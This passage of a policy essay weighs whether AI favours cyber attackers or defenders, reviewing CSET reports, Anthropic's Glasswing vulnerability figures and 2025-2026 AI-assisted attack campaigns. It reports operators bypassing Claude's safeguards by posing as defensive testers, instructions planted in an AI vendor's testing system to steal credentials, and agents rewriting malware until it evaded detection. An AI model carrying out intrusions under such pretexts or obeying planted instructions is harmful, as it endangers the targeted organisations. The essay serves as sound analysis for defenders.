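VulnCheck puts the share of flaws that attackers exploit at a steady 1.4 percent or so. A steady share of twice as many flaws means about twice as many exploited flaws, roughly 1,400 instead of 700. The share is provisional because attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws and nobody records exploitation that goes unnoticed. Zero Day Clock does not calculate a share, because the change in who issues identifiers inflated the number of recorded flaws but not the number of exploited ones.

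The 1.4 percent figure is rough, but it is far below the 62 percent of flaws that have an exploit by day 100 in the 2022 model. The two numbers measure different things, since most exploits never turn up in an attack. The exposure percentages are therefore best read as measures of attackers' opportunities, not as forecasts of break-ins.

The figures on fixing flaws are a more serious challenge to the model. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives partners access to its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's review of the project's public ledger found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, meaning about 4 percent were fixed. VulnCheck's post, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers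 with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), adds that the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes.

Four percent is probably too low. By November 30, confirmed patches had reached 629 out of 5,087, or 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Such a large jump after two months with 15 fixes suggests that the ledger had been lagging behind the actual work. The ledger also covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*.

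Still, 12 percent is low, and the delay is in the step that Lohn and Jackson thought mattered least. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, several maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they lacked the capacity to design fixes. In the 2022 data, most patches existed before the flaws became public. But writing and checking patches now delays volunteer projects that receive AI-generated reports in bulk, so better patch-writing tools would help them more than the model implies.

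Lohn and Jackson's model starts when a flaw becomes public. Most of these flaws had not yet been made public, but many soon will be. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the period before publication from 90 days to 30 for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest. In the model, publishing a flaw before its patch is ready raises exposure on day 100 only slightly if a patch soon follows, from about 31 to 37 percent. If no patch arrives by day 100, exposure is 62 percent.

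Exploits can also appear much faster than on the historical curve, where half of flaws have one by day 50. VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a free medical records system, after a batch of its flaws received identifiers on November 8, 2026. Attackers were exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours, Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, and the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks over the next 23 days. For this one product, that is close to the instant-exploit scenario. But the decoys were vulnerable on purpose, so they don't show how many clinics had installed the patches. The model's main result depends on patch installation, and none of the other 2026 figures measures it either.

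## 2023 to 2026: generative AI, AI agents and the 2020 judgments

In the three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bansemer co-authored work on securing AI systems, the risks of the most advanced models, AI agents and critical infrastructure. He and his co-authors did not revisit the 2020 judgments or say whether attackers or defenders gain more, so this work does not show that he changed his mind.

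### AI systems as targets

The 2023 work was mostly about protecting AI itself. The workshop report by Musser and colleagues covered attacks on machine learning systems. A blog post that CSET lists among Bansemer's publications argued that debates about safety and reliability had lost sight of the need to secure AI against malicious actors. *Skating to Where the Puck Is Going*, from October 2023, discussed how policymakers could anticipate risks from the most advanced models. CSET's summary describes those risks as novel and likely significant, but it is referring to AI risks of every kind, so it is weak evidence of greater concern about hacking.

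This work still bears on the offense-defense balance, because every AI system an organization adopts is something new to attack. In 2020, Buchanan, Bansemer and their co-authors listed the fragility of machine learning mainly as a reason for attackers to hesitate. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a problem for defenders. The report came out of a June 2024 workshop that Bansemer helped organize. Participants worried that employees would leak sensitive data to outside chatbots, and that AI connecting office computers to industrial controls would give intruders a path between them. Even the network map an operator draws up to see whether AI would be useful could be worth stealing.

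Criminals have since deliberately targeted AI systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking group that planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system and thereby obtained the credentials stored there. The group then tried similar methods on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. It wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

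### The 2024 workshop reports

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent if it has more complex goals, works in more complicated surroundings, plans and adapts on its own, and acts directly instead of advising a person. A chatbot that gives a hacker tips ranks low. A program that wins a staged hacking contest ranks higher, and one that carries out a real intrusion from a general instruction would rank high on all four counts. The paper, whose 18 authors include Lohn and Jackson, describes most existing automation in cyber operations as "relatively simple," which is consistent with the 2020 report.

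Agents were still unreliable. At the May 2024 workshop, the organizers asked one to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. Toner and colleagues explain that if an agent may fail at any step, it is less likely to complete longer tasks. For illustration, an agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish a 32-step task 19 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish it 72 percent of the time. Modest gains in reliability can therefore make a useless agent useful fairly suddenly.

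Two of the dangers they list would help attackers. Agents could let people with less technical skill carry out attacks, and could let more sophisticated attackers find and exploit vulnerabilities autonomously, which would shorten the already narrow window in which defenders can react. But they warn readers not to take this list of possible harms as the participants' view of how benefits and risks compare. They also expected cybersecurity to adopt agents early because software gives quick feedback on whether something worked, which applies to both attackers and defenders.

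Toner and colleagues, including Bansemer, write that the first agents built on language models were not practically useful, but showed that turning a text generator into a system that acts might take much less than people had thought. This sentence comes closer to revising the 2020 view than anything else Bansemer signed. In 2020, he and his co-authors had treated text generators as a way to write deceptive messages, and reinforcement learning as the way to move through a network. But the sentence is about agents in general and does not refer to the earlier report, and Bansemer was one of 18 people who signed it.

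In the more cautious infrastructure report, Crichton and colleagues found that generative AI was already improving spearphishing and was fairly useful for scripting, reconnaissance and translation, but was "not necessarily game-changing." They did not think AI necessarily created a new threat, because capable attackers were already targeting infrastructure. They thought AI would be more transformative if attackers used it to work out which systems and data flows to disrupt for the greatest effect.

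On defense, they called AI threat detection vitally important and wrote that small providers could hardly risk being left behind. This point most clearly continues Bansemer's 2021 call for investment. They also noted, as the 2020 report had not, that small utilities often run old or custom-built equipment that produces little usable data, so defenders at a local waterworks may have little or no advantage in data.

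Bansemer's 2025 piece with Kyle Miller is less related to the question. It is about DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters and run it. According to CSET's summary, Bansemer and Miller thought American export controls had probably pushed DeepSeek to find more efficient methods. The summary includes no conclusion about hacking.

### Lohn's 2025 analysis

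Andrew Lohn addressed the broad question directly in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. He thanked Bansemer for feedback, but the analysis is Lohn's own. He collected nine arguments that other writers had made for each side.

| For a defensive advantage | For an offensive advantage |
|---|---|
| Defenders design the digital terrain | Attackers need only one success |
| Defenders can be resilient | Attackers choose whom to strike |
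| Defenders can observe their own networks | Attackers choose when to strike |
| Defenders can put computing resources where they need them | Attackers choose their goals |
| Attackers must get through every defense | Targets are easy to find |
| There are more defenders than attackers | Defense has to be reliable |
| Attacks take time | Defense has more bureaucracy |
| Attacks risk escalation | The same flaws recur in many systems |
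| Attackers are illegitimate | Systems depend on one another, so failures spread |

He then asked how each argument would change as AI improved, from its level at the time to systems that break what now look like hard limits. For example, defenders have an advantage in computing resources. They can run a powerful AI agent on large servers, while an intruder must either use little computing on the victim's machines or exchange data with an outside server, and either may raise an alarm. Better AI could strengthen that advantage, but it could also strengthen an offensive one, because an attacker who can make many more independent attempts is more likely to succeed at least once.

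Lohn added 48 claims about the general character of cyber conflict and arrived at 44 expected effects. They point in different directions, so he gave no single answer. Tallying them would not have produced one, because he did not judge whether the original arguments were sound or how much each should count.

Lohn's policy brief for CSET is more useful on what could shift the advantage between attackers and defenders. The worst case for defenders is AI that becomes very good at finding new vulnerabilities or methods of attack. Lohn recommended funding provably secure software and ways to patch systems without shutting them down. He wanted designers to keep manual controls and require a person's approval before dangerous actions, such as deleting critical files. He also wanted AI developers to get more credit for reliability, which matters more to defenders, and less for novelty, which matters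 more to attackers.

In that brief, from May 2025, Lohn said layered defenses (defense in depth), in which an intruder who gets past one barrier meets another, appeared promising against large numbers of intelligent attackers. By December he was more worried. In a National Interest op-ed, summarized in CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), he argued that such core defenses break down against adaptive attackers working at large scale.

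An example with invented numbers helps reconcile the two positions. Suppose a network has four layers, and each stops nine attempts out of ten. An attacker who has to start again after every failure gets through about once in 10,000 attempts. One who keeps the ground already gained and retries the same layer needs only about 40 attempts on average, so extra layers do much less against an attacker who learns unless somebody is watching them. The network's protection then depends on the chance that a failed attempt raises an alarm and ends the attack. If that chance is 5 percent per failure, the adaptive attacker gets through all four layers about 23 percent of the time. If it is 50 percent, the attacker gets through about 0.1 percent of the time.

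### The November 2025 campaign

Lohn was responding to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 the company detected an espionage operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators got around Claude's safety features by pretending to be a security firm doing defensive tests, as the law firm Paul, Weiss recounts in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack*. They targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and only a few of the intrusions succeeded.

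Anthropic called this "a fundamental shift," and CFR's *China’s AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* announced a new era in cyber warfare. If AI does 80 to 90 percent of the work and people would otherwise have done all of it, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. The percentage doesn't measure how much better the attacks were. Nobody knows how many of the 30 targets a human team would have broken into, and it might have been the same few.

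### Deceptive messages

The 2020 report's most specific near-term forecast was that spearphishing would be among the first things to change, and this has held up well. Crichton and colleagues gave spearphishing as their example of a threat that language models had already increased by 2024.

By 2026 attackers had automated much more than the text of phishing messages, which Bansemer and his co-authors had concentrated on in 2020. Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Russian espionage operation that used AI to choose and register web addresses, set up servers, send the messages and watch for victims. Anthropic gives no click rates, so the case doesn't show that AI's messages fool more people than a skilled person's do.

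Attackers also gained access by means other than messages. Anthropic describes several groups of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment. Most of their intrusions began with compromised credentials. One operator searched 1.8 million Android apps for access keys that developers had left in the code.

### Data and expertise

Scarce expertise proved the weaker of these two constraints. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a 2017 finding that turning a vulnerability into a working exploit took about three weeks on average, and that researchers' skills went out of date in about three years. In 2026 Anthropic described Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, whose AI agents searched for flaws around the clock. One of their workflows produced more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month. A single French-speaking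 activist, using stolen access to AI models, broke into several political and media organizations and took about 140,000 records from a campaign management platform.

Anthropic concludes that AI has collapsed the gap in labor and tools between state operations and individuals. It also says that it chose its most notable cases and that they are not typical, so they show what a few unskilled or lightly staffed attackers can now do, but not how many are doing it. In 2020, Bansemer and his coauthors partly expected unskilled attackers to gain such abilities because they thought some machine learning tools would be packaged for beginners, but they did not expect a single general-purpose product to fill that role.

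In 2020, the difficulty for attackers was that they needed data from inside a network to train a system to operate there. A language model already has broad knowledge, and an agent can examine an unfamiliar network once it is inside. Some of the criminals Anthropic caught did not understand the systems they had entered and left the details to AI. The Russian operators got around the problem another way, by checking their malicious software against known security products. When a product detected the software, agents altered it until it passed.

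But this replaces only some of the missing data. Commercial security products are the same everywhere, and an attacker can study them at leisure. A ministry still has the advantage of knowing its own normal traffic patterns, which an intruder doesn't know.

### Reinforcement learning

Buchanan and colleagues were right that software able to choose its own steps would matter most, but largely wrong about how it would be developed. They imagined a system that practiced attacks on simulated networks until it could handle real ones. The agents of 2025 and 2026 are instead language models connected to ordinary tools by fairly simple software. The 2020 report discussed GPT-3, a predecessor of these models, but considered only its ability to write text.

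The forecast was partly right. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models after the models have learned from text, and Toner and colleagues note that an agent built this way fits the classic reinforcement learning scheme, in which a system acts, observes the result and acts again. The timing also roughly fits, since the 2020 paper called it imprudent to rule out a usable system for attackers "within the next few years," and the Chinese campaign came less than five years later.

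### The kill chain

The stages of an attack have not changed. Anthropic could still sort the Russian operators' activity into reconnaissance, initial access, data collection and maintaining access. The rough gauge from 2020, whether attackers keep a command-and-control channel open, also shows no change, since the operators kept theirs open and used AI to monitor it. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* similarly argues that fears of autonomous attacks are misplaced and that the urgent problem is AI making existing methods faster.

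Who does the work within and between the stages has changed. In most of the 2026 cases, AI carried out or coordinated the operation, while people set the targets and reviewed what was stolen. One of the criminal groups went from a single stolen key to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Software that decides how to proceed through several stages is close to what the 2020 forecast placed in the longer term. The forecast of no fundamental change to the kill chain in the near to mid term looks sound through 2024. From late 2025, it holds only if "the kill chain" means the list of stages and not the labor needed to get through them.

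### Powerful states and open-weight models

Ben Buchanan and colleagues suggested that machine learning might favor states that were already powerful, but warned that the barriers might not last. Both claims have some support. The strongest models come from a few companies, mostly American, which can decide who gets to use them. One of these models, Anthropic's Mythos, found flaws in basic open-source software that automated tests and human experts had missed for decades. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, Buchanan, who now advises Anthropic, discussed whether the war would change if Ukraine had such a model and Russia did not.

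How long such a lead lasts depends partly on open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them or monitor their use. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on them as the best closed models from February 2026. The higher figure comes from simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these networks as a closed model from November 2025. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.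 A full-length attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with the closed models.

AISI warns that the result does not predict whether open models will soon match Mythos's jump. In a joint test published by CAISI (2026), AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, was still well below the latest closed models. The security company Irregular saw signs that open models were catching up on long tasks. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on one of the company's test suites at the end of 2025. Closed models began solving parts of it in early 2026, and Kimi K3 now has too.

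Four to seven months gives defenders little time. On the patch-installation curve that Lohn and Jackson used in 2022, 43 percent of systems still lack an available patch after four months and 23 percent after seven. The powerful states therefore do have an advantage, but in this form it is a head start of months, and using it requires faster patching than has been usual.

### Who gains more now

In *Tipping the Scales* (CNAS, 2025), Caleb Withers argues that AI has so far helped defenders by letting them respond to new threats quickly and at scale, but that more autonomous models may soon reverse this. One of his reasons is that the most capable models are becoming more expensive to run. This could hurt defenders in particular, because an attacker can spend heavily on one target while defenders have to protect everything. Bansemer gave feedback on drafts of the paper, but this does not mean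 he endorsed it.

Lennart Maschmeyer, the cyber conflict scholar who wrote the Lawfare article on automation, argues the opposite. He says AI is strong at detection, which is a defender's task, and large organizations have the data for it. He calls the result an "Automation Gap" that widens as the stakes rise, and he expects AI to calm cyber conflict between states. But he warns that if attacks get harder, a state may gamble on a single dramatic strike, which raises the risk of accidental escalation.

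The Chinese campaign gives Maschmeyer some support, since most of its well-resourced targets seem to have kept the attackers out. However, Anthropic uncovered the operation by monitoring how people used its model. Nobody could have monitored the attackers this way if they had run an open-weight model on their own machines.

The Russian operation is evidence against Maschmeyer's case, though weaker evidence than it first appears. Software that rebuilds itself whenever a security product recognizes it defeats detection based on known signatures, and Anthropic's warning is about relying on such static methods alone. His case is stronger where defenders look for unusual behavior, because rewritten software still has to copy the files or take over the accounts.

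Officials and practitioners disagree in much the same way. In June 2026, an international alliance of intelligence agencies warned that AI models able to overwhelm government and business defenses were months away (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*). In September, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reported experts' view that established security controls could largely contain the danger. Both views can be true, because many organizations have never put those controls in place.

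Withers's argument therefore seems stronger for small organizations, which have little data and few people to respond to an alarm, while Maschmeyer's seems stronger for large ones that monitor their networks closely. The best public tests cannot yet show how much monitoring helps, because AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for a model that sets off an alarm.
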